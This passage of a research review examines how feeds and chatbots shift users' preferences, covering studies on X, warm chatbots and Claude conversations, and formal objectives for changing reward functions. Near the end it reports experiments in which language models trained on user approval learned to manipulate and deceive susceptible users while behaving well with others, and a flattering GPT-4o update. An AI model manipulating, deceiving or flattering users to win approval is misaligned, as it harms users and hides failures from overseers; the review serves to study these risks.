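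In the 2023 preprint of the study, Milli and colleagues report that users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much the answers vary, and researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small.) But users wanted the ranked political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranked tweets also expressed more anger and left users feeling worse about the other political side. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed, so time spent was a poor measure of which political tweets they wanted.

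The users answered these questions about a single moment, so the study measures a gap between behaviour and stated preferences, which could exist even if nobody's preferences had ever changed. Stated preferences also have drawbacks. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets users said they wanted, it contained less hostility towards the user's own side but about as much towards the other side.

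A later study suggests where the gap comes from. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) collected the feeds of 715 Americans on X (formerly Twitter) in autumn 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values users said they held. Users mostly chose to follow accounts that matched their values (average correlation 0.30). But among posts from those accounts, the algorithm tended to promote those that matched less well (correlation −0.15). The mismatch was mainly among Democrats. In a repeat of the study, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

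Epstein and colleagues think replies may explain this. People often reply to a post because they object to it, and X's published code gives a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. In their data, the posts that users liked or reposted fit their values fairly well, but the posts that Democrats replied to did not. This evidence comes from only 149 participants, and nobody has yet tested whether replying to objectionable posts causes the feed to show more of them. Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat every response to a post as a sign that the user wants it.

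### Switching X's algorithm on and off

To find out whether a feed changes its users, researchers have to vary the feed. In 2023 X let its users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, and Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues used this choice to run an experiment without the company's help (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). They randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the 4,965 people who finished had been using the ranked feed before the experiment.

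The other 1,206 people had been using the chronological feed. Those who switched to the ranked feed ended up with more conservative opinions than those who stayed. On an index that combined all the questions about policy and current events, the difference was 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. The change seems to have come mostly from Republicans and independents.

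The experiment measured three of the four outcomes. People who switched to the ranked feed changed their behaviour, becoming less likely to cut down on X. Their opinions about Trump and the war in Ukraine also changed. Their ranking of policy priorities, which is a preference in the strict sense because it compares options, shifted by 0.11 standard deviations. However, the ranking concerned what the government should do rather than how they wanted to spend their own lives. Their party loyalties and dislike of the other party did not detectably change.

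Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Users who switched differed from those who stayed on the ranked feed by about 0.02 standard deviations on the same index, which could easily be chance.

Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so it doesn't show whether the algorithm's effects reverse. The two results come from different people, who had chosen different feeds beforehand. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and education, and the asymmetry remained. They accept that the groups might still differ in ways they didn't measure, such as how much control people like to have.

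The researchers suggest that the ranked feed leads people to follow accounts whose posts they keep seeing after turning the algorithm off. About 12% of the people who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts at the end of the study, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological one. Elster's test for adaptation was whether a preference reverses when the old circumstances return. If this explanation is right, turning off the algorithm doesn't bring those circumstances back.

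The same explanation might account for a well-known null result. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the ranked one, and detected no effect on their political attitudes. But most of these users had presumably spent years following accounts that the algorithm recommended. Deactivating Facebook altogether is a bigger change, and it did reduce political polarisation in a 2018 experiment.

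Sometimes people seem to want something before a system recommends it. Milli and colleagues note research finding that viewers often reached extreme political channels on YouTube through subscriptions and links from other sites. Many people had suspected that YouTube's recommendations were leading viewers there, but this later finding suggests that at least some viewers were already looking for such material.

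### Predictions that help make themselves true

Engineers often judge a recommender by whether people click on what it recommends, and researchers usually describe it as estimating what users prefer and giving them more of it. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, doubt that clicks give these systems genuine information about the preferences that matter for people's welfare. They object that the field has no coherent account of how preference, choice and welfare are connected.

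A recommender's prediction can help make itself true. For example, a video site's recommender might predict that 1,000 of its 2,000 users will like pottery videos and that the other 1,000 won't. The site shows pottery to the first group, and 300 of them watch. It shows none to the second group, and only 10 of them search for it and watch. These results make the prediction look accurate, but if the site had shown pottery to the second group as well, 280 of them might have watched. In that case, nearly all of the difference between the groups came from what the site showed them.

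*Performative Prediction* (2023) uses the term "performativity" for a prediction's influence on the outcome it predicts. It traces the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who thought this influence made economic forecasting futile. Some predictions defeat themselves, as when drivers avoid a road because of a forecast traffic jam, but recommendations tend to fulfil themselves. Economists later argued that one can in principle find a prediction that matches the outcome it causes.

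Such a prediction is weak evidence of what people wanted beforehand, as a simple example shows. Let *f*(*p*) be the share of users who watch pottery videos when the system predicts that a share *p* will. The prediction is right when *p* = *f*(*p*). Suppose that *f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*, because 10% of users would watch without any promotion and a higher prediction makes the site promote pottery more. The system starts by predicting 10%, and 18% watch. Engineers retrain it on that result, so it predicts 18%, and 24% watch. If they keep retraining it, the figure rises towards 50%, where the prediction is perfect even though four fifths of that audience would not be watching without the promotion.

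Even so, perhaps nobody's preferences have changed. Some of the extra viewers may always have liked pottery but never come across a video about it. Some may watch whatever appears first. Others may have come to want pottery videos after seeing a few. The record of clicks looks the same in each case. To distinguish these cases, the site would have to ask people what they would rather watch before recommending anything, then withhold the recommendation from a random half of those it expected to click, and later let everyone choose from an unranked list.

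That test would not help if a user had no earlier preference to find. Brown mentions research suggesting that people construct some preferences only when someone asks about them. Such preferences also make it harder to correct for a system's influence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes two attitudes to performativity that Khosrowi distinguished in earlier work and found unsatisfactory. One treats a prediction's effect as potentially good, and the other tries to model how people respond to the prediction and cancel out its effect. To cancel out a feed's effect on what a user wants, an engineer needs to know what the user would have wanted without it. If the user had never thought about pottery, there may be no definite answer.

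### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Chatbots and writing assistants can put a point of view into words for the user. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a language model set up to argue for one side. Independent judges found that the assistant affected the opinions people expressed in their posts, and it also shifted the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

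The assistant may have persuaded some participants with its arguments. Others may have come to agree with what they had just written, much as Brehm's students came to like the toaster they had chosen. Jakesch and colleagues measured behaviour and then opinion, but someone can decide that social media is bad for society and still want to spend the evening on it. The survey also came soon after the writing, so we don't know whether the new opinions lasted.

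Research on persuasion by language models has mostly concerned beliefs. In *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, Jones and Bergen (2024) define influence as changing someone's beliefs or behaviour, without treating preferences as a separate category. They also note that persuasive models might have little overall effect, for instance if people use them on both sides of an argument and the effects cancel out.

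A change of belief can be an improvement. Jones and Bergen describe work by Costello and colleagues, who found that language models could reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories, partly because the models had information about obscure versions of the theories and the usual replies to them. A person who gives up a false belief about vaccines may then want a vaccine, but researchers would have to ask people whether they want one to show that.

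### Four weeks with a friendly chatbot

The best evidence that a chatbot can change what people want comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered a language model's internal workings to produce five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions' replies included jokes, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to a version and had them talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Half of the study covered personal and emotional topics, and the other half covered British politics.

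Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that he barely enjoys. In a study of chatbots, participants rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones after their first conversation, on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the gap was only 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions a little and come to like the cold ones more.

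Their wish for more AI companionship did not fade in the same way. People who had talked to the warmer versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. At the end of the month, their reported wish to seek AI companionship in future was also 5.8 points stronger, after adjusting for their answers at the start. This effect was largest for moderately warm versions, not the warmest. In a separate trial with 1,506 people, a single conversation had no detectable effect on this wish a month later.

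This is closer to a preference shift than anything in the experiments on feeds, because the participants said how much they wanted something for themselves. But a rating of how much someone wants AI companionship doesn't specify the alternative. A participant might now prefer a chatbot to an empty evening while still much preferring a friend to a chatbot. The study also compared warm and cold versions of a chatbot, so it does not show how either group would have differed from people who never used one.

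The participants' behaviour gave weaker evidence. At the end of the study, 44% chose to take extra time to say goodbye to the chatbot, but on average those who had used the warmer versions were no more likely to do so than those who had used the colder ones. Most participants still thought that AI is not conscious, though users of the warmer versions gave answers about 5 points closer to thinking that it is. A mistaken belief that AI is conscious might explain part of the new want in some participants, who would then resemble Carlsmith's Alfred, who wants to make his robot puppy happy.

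Kirk and colleagues found that warmth made no discernible difference to people's emotional health or social lives after a month. People felt slightly better just after talking to a warm version, but this effect shrank over the weeks. Participants who discussed personal matters ended the month with marginally worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Warmth therefore increased demand for chatbots that didn't measurably benefit people, though the warmth itself did no measurable harm.

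Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their ratings changed over time. About 23% came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, and 14% did the reverse. Some people would fall into each group by chance, so comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one extra person came to want it more while liking it less. This pattern resembles dependence, but people who show it may still endorse the want on reflection, just as people sometimes stand by a habit they enjoy less than they used to, such as phoning their parents every Sunday.

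### Conversations that users liked and later regretted

Few studies come close to addressing what users would reject. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four authors worked. The researchers used language models to look for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. For instance, some people asked Claude for the exact words to send to a romantic partner, sent them, and came back for the next message.

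Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's view of reality, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues note that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe form of at least one of the three risks, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

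These figures describe what might happen to the user, but Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that it had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, sometimes acting on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator. In 0.018%, a user had apparently acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a message that Claude wrote, immediately regretted it and said it wasn't like them. The true rates could be higher, since people who regret a message may never tell the chatbot. The classification is also imprecise, and the researchers saw each conversation on its own, with no information about the rest of the user's life.

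Sharma and colleagues also studied how users rated such conversations, using a separate sample of more than 500,000 that had received a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds, and to those in which a user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Approval was well below average for conversations with signs that the user had acted or judged against their own values.

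The difference probably depends on what the user noticed. Someone who has just become convinced that his neighbours are spying on him will think the chatbot has been very helpful, while someone whose girlfriend has blocked him because of a message he didn't write can see that something went wrong. A thumbs up given at the time is therefore weak evidence of whether a person would approve of the influence if he understood it. The user is also rating the whole conversation, and nobody knows how he would have rated a more careful reply.

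People in these conversations regret things they did. A man who wishes he hadn't sent a message may have wanted the same thing all along, such as to reconcile with his girlfriend. The study is therefore evidence of regretted actions and false beliefs, but not of new preferences that people later rejected.

Risky conversations became more common in the rated sample during 2025, but Sharma and colleagues can't say why. New versions of Claude came out around then, but users may also have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

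### Interests that people are glad to have found

Brown argues that recommenders can be good for people as well as bad. They often work against what Frankfurt called higher-order desires, because clicks and viewing time don't show that someone wants to stop watching. But they can also help people understand themselves. Brown describes a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and is unhappy in it. She doesn't realise that she wants to paint until a colleague asks whether she always saw herself as a lawyer. A recommender might prompt the same question by showing her a series of painting videos.

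A feed usually gives no reason for its suggestions, unlike a colleague, who can explain why she asked. The lawyer might conclude from the videos that she is a painter at heart, when the system showed them because other people who work late tend to finish them. Brown therefore wants recommenders that users can control and that explain their suggestions. His case for the benefits is philosophical and would be stronger with evidence about how often people discover interests this way and keep them.

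Users in the Twitter study wanted the ranked tweets slightly more overall, despite disliking the political ones. Epstein and colleagues found that people follow accounts that fit their values, so users can steer a feed fairly well when they choose deliberately. In the study by Kirk and colleagues, participants came to like the colder chatbots more with use, and rated them just as helpful as the warm ones. They may have learned to appreciate the colder chatbots. None of these findings shows that a recommender led someone to a new interest that she later endorsed.

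### How large and how lasting are the changes?

The table sorts the findings by outcome. It leaves out the studies by Milli and Epstein and their colleagues, which compared feeds with people's stated wishes or values but did not measure whether those wishes or values changed.

| | Behaviour | Beliefs and opinions | Preferences | Preferences that users would reject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
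| Gauthier and colleagues | More use of X and more conservative accounts followed | More conservative views on Trump and Ukraine | Different policy priorities | Not measured |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Posts closer to the assistant's view | Opinions of social media shifted | Not measured | Not measured |
| Kirk and colleagues | No average difference in goodbyes | Slightly more belief in AI consciousness | Stronger wish for AI companionship | Not measured |
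| Sharma and colleagues | Some users sent messages that Claude wrote | Some users adopted false beliefs | Not measured | Regret about actions, not about preferences |

The measured preference shifts are small on average. A shift of a tenth of a standard deviation in policy priorities, or 6 points out of 100 in the wish for AI companionship, would be hard to notice in one person. But a few people may have changed more than the average, and small changes may matter politically when millions of people use the same feed. The trials lasted four to seven weeks, while many people have used these platforms for years. Longer use might increase the effects, or people might get used to the system and stop responding to it.

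It is harder to say how long the changes last. Participants in the X experiment answered the final survey while they were still being paid to use their assigned feed, and Kirk and colleagues measured the wish for companionship just as the daily conversations ended. Someone who is about to lose a chatbot may want it more that week than a month later. The accounts that people followed on X are a reason to expect some of the change to last, but the researchers did not check later.

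The researchers in these studies didn't ask people whether they wanted the preferences they had acquired. Kirk and colleagues could have come close by contacting their participants again after six months, asking each to rank evenings spent with a chatbot, with a friend and alone, and then showing her how she had answered the same question before the trial. If she was dismayed by the difference, that would be good evidence that the shift was unwelcome, but pleasure would be weaker evidence that it was welcome, because the month of conversations might also have changed what pleased her.

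## Why might an AI system learn to change preferences, and can a better objective prevent it?

Sharma and colleagues found that users sometimes give a thumbs up to conversations that mislead them. A chatbot trained to collect as many of these ratings as possible could get more by helping people better or by making them easier to please, and no one could tell from the ratings alone which had happened.

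Nobody has to intend this. Engineers choose a reward function, the numerical score that they train the system to maximise. In a common kind of training called reinforcement learning, the system then finds out by trial and error what raises the score:

1. The system tries out different replies or recommendations.
2. Users react, and the reward function turns their reactions into scores.
3. The training procedure makes whatever came before high scores more likely.
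4. The cycle repeats, often a great many times.

If an early recommendation happens to leave people with tastes that are easier to satisfy, later scores go up. Step 3 then makes that recommendation more common, just as it would if the recommended film had been good.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define an incentive to influence people without mentioning intention. An objective creates this incentive if every policy that does best by it makes the person's preferences develop differently than if the system had done nothing. A policy is a rule for what the system does in each situation. The definition includes side effects. For example, a system scored only on being unpredictable would act at random, and its recommendations might still change what people want. Other researchers use "incentive" more narrowly, for cases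 in which the system could raise its score by controlling the person's preferences directly. The broader definition suits anyone whose main concern is what happens to the user.

### A reward function that changes

The usual mathematical model of such a system is a Markov decision process. The system observes the state of the world and acts, the world changes, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. Carroll and colleagues add the person's "cognitive state", which is anything about her that affects how she evaluates things, and give each cognitive state its own reward function. The system's actions can change her cognitive state as well as the world. They call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

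An invented example shows what the change does to the arithmetic. A food app chooses three times what to put in front of a customer. It can offer a healthy meal or a snack, which she then eats, or show her an advert. The advert gives her a lasting craving for snacks. Her scores are as follows:

| | Healthy meal | Snack | Advert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the advert | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| After the advert | 0 | 3 | 0 |

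Let *R*(*θ*, *a*) be the score she gives to action *a* when her cognitive state is *θ*. She begins in state *θ*₀ and is in state *θ*₃ after the third action. To add up how well the app has served her, we have to decide which *θ* to use when scoring each action. Three obvious choices are her preferences at that moment, at the end and at the start.

| | By her preferences at each moment | By her final preferences | By her first preferences |
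| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three healthy meals | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Advert, snack, snack | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 − 1 − 1 = −2 |

An app that maximises either of the first two totals will show the advert, while one that maximises the third will serve healthy meals. Under the final preferences, the app could also serve two snacks that she dislikes and then show the advert. Because she then craves snacks, the total judged by her final preferences is again 6, although by her preferences at each moment it would be −2.

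The model's "preferences" are broader than the comparative attitudes philosophers mean by the word. Carroll and colleagues treat a person's reward function as whatever the best available method would learn from her about how she currently evaluates things. Such methods also pick up moods, mistaken beliefs and hunger. Someone who has just eaten breakfast gives a low score to a second breakfast, but few people would say her preferences have changed. A high score after an influence may therefore come from a false belief, as with the fox and the grapes, and the model will not distinguish this from a change in preference unless someone has found a way to measure the two separately.

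### Can one add up scores from different preferences?

The total of 6 assumes that the customer's scores before and after the advert are on the same scale. A snack scores 3 when she has the craving, but it may not be three times as good for her as a healthy meal was before, because she may just score everything more generously when she is excited. Suppose that one point with the craving is worth *c* points without it. The advert plan is then worth 6*c*, which beats the 3 points for healthy meals only if *c* is more than one half. Nothing she has told the app determines *c*. Pettigrew's weighted average for past and future selves also needed a common scale.

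Carroll and colleagues construct a case that makes the assumption look worse. A person has two possible cognitive states. In the first, she scores being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. In the second, she scores being left alone at 25 and being influenced at 20. Influencing her puts her in the second state, and leaving her alone returns her to the first. Over three steps starting in the first state, leaving her alone throughout gives 5 + 5 + 5 = 15. Influencing her twice and then leaving her alone gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45 by her preferences at each moment, so a system that maximises this total will influence her. It does so even though both sets of preferences, applied to all three steps, rate leaving her alone throughout 10 points higher.

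The numbers measure her evaluations of what the system does, and in both states she evaluates the influence as worse than being left alone. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect that agreement. If the numbers instead measured happiness on a common scale, a defender of the total could seriously argue that she is happier in the second state and should want to be in it.

Another reply is that the customer's first scores were too mild. If she hates the idea of acquiring a craving, she should have scored the advert at −100, and then showing it would not be worthwhile. This works only if she can adjust her scores before she has the craving but not after. Once she has it, she could equally score a life without snacks at −1,000, and the two sets of scores would grow more extreme in response to each other without end. Carroll and colleagues compare this to strategic voting.

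### Why the first preferences are not a safe choice

Using only the customer's first preferences protects her from the advert, but it also blocks changes she would welcome. For example, the app could offer a cookery lesson instead of the advert, her usual pasta instead of the healthy meal, and a spicy lentil dish she doesn't yet like instead of the snack. At first, pasta scores 1, lentils −1 and the lesson 0. After the lesson, lentils score 3 and pasta 0. She is delighted with her new taste, has learned something true about food and would recommend the lesson. But by her first preferences, the lesson and two lentil dishes total −2, so the app will always serve pasta.

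Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They imagine a therapy chatbot whose designers learn what a client, Charlie, wants at the start and then train it to satisfy those wants over many conversations. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again every few months might not help, because if the chatbot has kept his views from changing, he will give the same answers.

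A system whose objective doesn't depend on the customer's later preferences may still change them as a side effect. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that follows his first preferences will urge him to write. Once he lives as a poet, he is miserable and wants to stop, and he now scores each further step as a poet at −10. The assistant keeps urging him to write because each poem still scores highly under his first preferences. It never aimed to make him hate poetry, and his hatred doesn't affect its score.

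The lesson and the advert have the same numbers, so an objective that depends only on those numbers must treat them alike. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two examples. In the first, a system exposes Bob to conspiracy theories. Beforehand he scores this at −100 and being left alone at 10, but once he believes the theories he scores more of them at 100 and being left alone at −100. In the second, an AI personal trainer nudges Diana to exercise when she is tired and wants to be left alone, and she is glad of the nudges once she has exercised. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet most people would want to stop the first system and would at least hesitate to stop the second.

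The numbers seem to omit whatever makes the stories different, such as whether the theories are false. A designer who measured that and added it to the model would get different numbers for Bob and Diana. But this means that scores for outcomes are not enough, and that somebody has to decide which facts about an influence make it acceptable. Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could collect all the relevant facts for a system that discusses everything with everyone.

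### Looking less far ahead

If the trouble comes from a system's later gains, an engineer could make the system ignore them. A system's horizon is the number of steps over which it adds up its score. With a horizon of one step, the food app compares 1 for a healthy meal with 0 for the advert and serves the meal. With two steps, the advert and a snack total 3 and two meals total 2, so the app shows the advert. With ten steps, the advert plan totals 27 and the meals total 10.

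Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for simple cases in which a person has two possible sets of preferences, nothing happens by chance and she can't return to the first set once she has left it. Suppose the system can get a higher long-run average score after changing her preferences than it ever could without changing them. If it maximises her scores at each moment, then the best policy will always change her preferences once the planning horizon is long enough. These conditions are fairly weak, since many influences make people a little easier to satisfy. But the theorem concerns the best possible policy, which a real system may never find.

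Shorter horizons prevent influence that takes many steps to carry out or to raise the score, but they can encourage other kinds. Clickbait raises the score immediately but later makes users stop trusting the recommendations, an effect that a system optimizing only the next step ignores. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. However, a longer horizon might reward a system for getting users into compulsive habits, which a one-step system couldn't plan to do.

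It is also hard to know how far ahead a system plans, because one that picks a single video at a time can still learn a long-term strategy through retraining. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, predicting for each how long the user's whole session would last. Suppose engineers release such a system, record how long sessions last, retrain the predictions on these records and release it again. Each round improves the choice of the next video, given how the system will choose the ones after it. Carroll and colleagues point out that this is a standard procedure for finding the best long-term policy. If the predictions are accurate and users' behaviour follows stable patterns, repeated retraining will arrive at the same result as planning over the whole session. Real predictions are imperfect and users' behaviour is less stable, so nobody knows how much such recommenders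 have learned to influence users over the long term in this way.

### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including the three in the example. The table applies each to the food app. It assumes that the app can also do nothing, and that doing nothing would score 0 with or without the craving and leave the customer's preferences unchanged.

| Objective | Which preferences count | What the app does | Main weakness |
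| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | Advert, then two snacks | Rewards undue influence |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Advert and two snacks, in any order | Ignores all her earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Hers at the start | Three healthy meals | Locks in her first preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each moment without the app | Three healthy meals | Can't improve on how she would have changed anyway |
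| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the app may not alter how they develop | Three healthy meals | Forbids good influence along with bad |
| Myopic reward | Hers now, for the next step only | Three healthy meals | Misses influence that pays at once |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every set that she could come to have | Three healthy meals, or two and a snack | Often too cautious |

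Most of them serve healthy meals here, but the example makes them look better than they are because its only influence is a bad one, the advert. If the cookery lesson replaced the advert, the same entries would mean that most of them never offer the lesson.

The objective based on natural shifts allows people to change their minds, unlike the one based on first preferences. But the changes that happen without the app need not be good. If a billboard on the customer's way to work would have given her the craving, the app should serve snacks under this objective, even if it happened to prevent the craving. The objective also fails the poet, whose ambition existed before the assistant and would have lasted without it.

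Adding a constraint against altering a person's preferences fixes the poet's case, since the assistant may no longer turn him into someone who hates his work. But the constraint also prevents the system from doing almost anything that matters to people. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues discuss, the only policy this objective allows is to do nothing. The myopic objective is less strict, but it fails whenever influence is enjoyable in itself. If the advert were funny enough to score 2 before the craving, an app that looked one step ahead would show it immediately.

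A privileged objective scores everything by the one set of preferences that the designers consider right. If they choose the craving, the app will serve three snacks straight away for a total of 9. It won't need the advert, since it no longer matters whether she has the craving. If the designers choose well, Carroll and colleagues see nothing wrong with the result. They count Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as a privileged objective, and it has the difficulties of idealised preferences.

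Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, tries to avoid choosing between the sets of preferences a person could come to have. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if it does at least as well as inaction by every one of those sets. Among the policies that pass, the system must pick one that is Pareto efficient, meaning no other passing policy is better by one set of preferences without being worse by another. The rule needs no common scale because it never adds one set's scores to another's. It rules out the advert plan because that plan scores −2 by her first preferences, while inaction scores 0.

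Two plans pass the rule in the food example. Three healthy meals score 3 by her first preferences and 0 with the craving, while two healthy meals and a snack score 1 and 3 respectively. The second plan passes even though she doesn't want the snack, because she would like it if she had a craving that she need never acquire. This odd result comes from counting every possible set of preferences, including those that only an improper influence could produce. The rule can also stop the system from acting. If the craving made healthy meals so disgusting that they scored −4, no plan that served any food would pass.

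ParetoUD does better when a person's possible selves agree that her present situation is bad. Carroll and colleagues imagine Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would be glad to have chosen whichever career came about, but Taylor now and both future selves would prefer either career to staying stuck. ParetoUD lets an assistant argue for either one but doesn't specify which, so the assistant might in effect choose at random what Taylor comes to love.

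Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that inaction always counts as unambiguously desirable, so the rule would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. This is a little unfair, because the second half of the rule rejects inaction when another policy does better by one set of preferences and no worse by the rest. But such policies may be rare when a person's possible selves really disagree, as Carroll and colleagues admit.

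Carroll and colleagues also match these objectives to existing methods. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks resemble the real-time objective, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. Language models are usually trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies after reading them. This resembles the final objective if a reply is treated as a series of words that could sway the reader, and the myopic objective if the whole reply is treated as a single step. One would expect the final objective to lead to flattery and confident errors. These matches depend on strong assumptions, such as that the system can infer a user's cognitive state from what it observes. In practice, training mixes the judgments of many people in many states, and there is no reason to expect that mixture to strike the right balance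 between them.

### Limits measured against a baseline

Instead of looking for an objective that makes influence unprofitable, one can let the system pursue an imperfect objective and limit how far it may change people. Kanwal and Tran propose this as one of several constraints. They compare a person's expected preferences under the system with her expected preferences under a baseline policy. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance between the two at time *t*. The system has to satisfy two conditions:

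- the cumulative bound: Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, where *T* is the last step and *B* is a total budget for influence
- the per-step bound: Δ(*t*) ≤ *δ* at every step.

In the food app example, the customer's preference is the score she gives a snack minus the score she gives a healthy meal. This is −2 before the advert and 3 after it, a shift of 5. If the baseline is inaction, it stays at −2, because her preference doesn't change without the app. An advert at the first step puts her 5 away from the baseline after each of the three steps, for a total of 15. A budget of 10 would forbid that but allow the same advert at the second step, where the total would be 10. A per-step bound of 4 would forbid the advert at every step.

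Kanwal and Tran intend the second bound to limit how fast preferences change, but as they write it, it limits how far preferences are from the baseline at any moment. With *δ* set at 5, the app could produce the whole craving overnight. To limit speed, they would have to bound the change in Δ from one step to the next. The first bound is too strict over long periods, because a lasting change adds to the total at every step. Eventually, even a small and welcome change, such as a taste for lentils, will exceed any fixed limit.

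Comparing averages can also miss influence. Suppose a news app is equally likely to push a reader to the left or to the right, by the same distance. Her expected position is the same as under the baseline, so Δ is zero, even though she is certain to end up somewhere she would not have been otherwise. Carroll and colleagues' definition counts this as influence because it compares the probabilities of every path her preferences might take, not just the average.

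Any such limit also needs a baseline that does not itself unduly influence preferences. Carroll and colleagues use inaction as the baseline but admit that it is hard to define in practice. A recommender has to show something. A chronological feed favours people who post often, and a feed ranked by votes favours whatever most voters like. In their clickbait example, they treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a site ranked by votes would show it anyway, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary.

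Even after turning off X's algorithm, a person may keep opinions that it helped to form. If the baseline starts today, those opinions count as natural, so any attempt to undo the earlier influence would count as new influence and use up part of the budget.

The underfed woman raises the same difficulty, though technology didn't shape her preferences. If inaction is the baseline, she goes on thinking that good wives eat last. A chatbot that told her how wives eat in the next valley might move her as far from that baseline as one that praised her for going hungry, and the bounds would then restrict both equally. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where people's existing preferences reflect structural harm, such as discrimination or addiction. They suggest that the right baseline depends on the setting. For example, one might compare a teaching system with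 a human tutor rather than with no teaching.

That is sensible for teaching, where people broadly agree on what a good tutor does. It helps less with the woman, because her mother, the nurse and Enoch would each choose a different baseline for her. Enoch's would presumably be an upbringing without injustice, and nobody can observe what she would have wanted after that. With a bound, an engineer can tell how much influence a system has had relative to some alternative, but not whether that alternative was any better for her. A bound is still useful as an alarm, particularly for a food app or a video site that has no good reason to change anyone very much.

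### Training experiments

Carroll and three co-authors tested the mechanism in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), using simulated users whose preferences changed in response to what a recommender showed them. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement learned to move these users towards preferences that were easier to satisfy. The researchers also trained a model to predict such shifts from records of past behaviour, and penalised recommenders for moving users' preferences too far from how they would have developed without interference. The penalised recommenders avoided most of the manipulative behaviour and still got a fair amount of engagement.

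The researchers built the users in that experiment to be susceptible. The result is good evidence that a system will learn to make preferences easier to satisfy if training gives it a way to do so, but it doesn't show how many ways there are to do this to real people. The penalty also worked in a setting where the researchers could check its estimates against the users' actual preferences, which no company can do with its customers. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues still describe it as an open question whether commercial recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies.

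In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained language models to win approval from simulated users in conversations about everyday matters. The models learned to manipulate and deceive some users when this earned better ratings. When only a small minority of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise them and behaved properly with everyone else, so an average over all conversations would have looked reassuring. Mixing in ordinary safety training, or using another model to filter out bad replies, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

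Language models played the users in this experiment, and the models being trained were much weaker than the ones people use now. The experiment also measured approval, and a user can approve of a reply because it deceived him, even if his preferences haven't changed. So the experiment supports the first part of the mechanism, that training on approval rewards whatever produces approval, better than the second part, that this training will also produce new preferences.

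A milder case involving real users followed in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the parts of the training that had kept flattery in check. Before the release, users who tested the new version had seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers had said it felt slightly off.

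## How can an AI system influence people without manipulating what they want?

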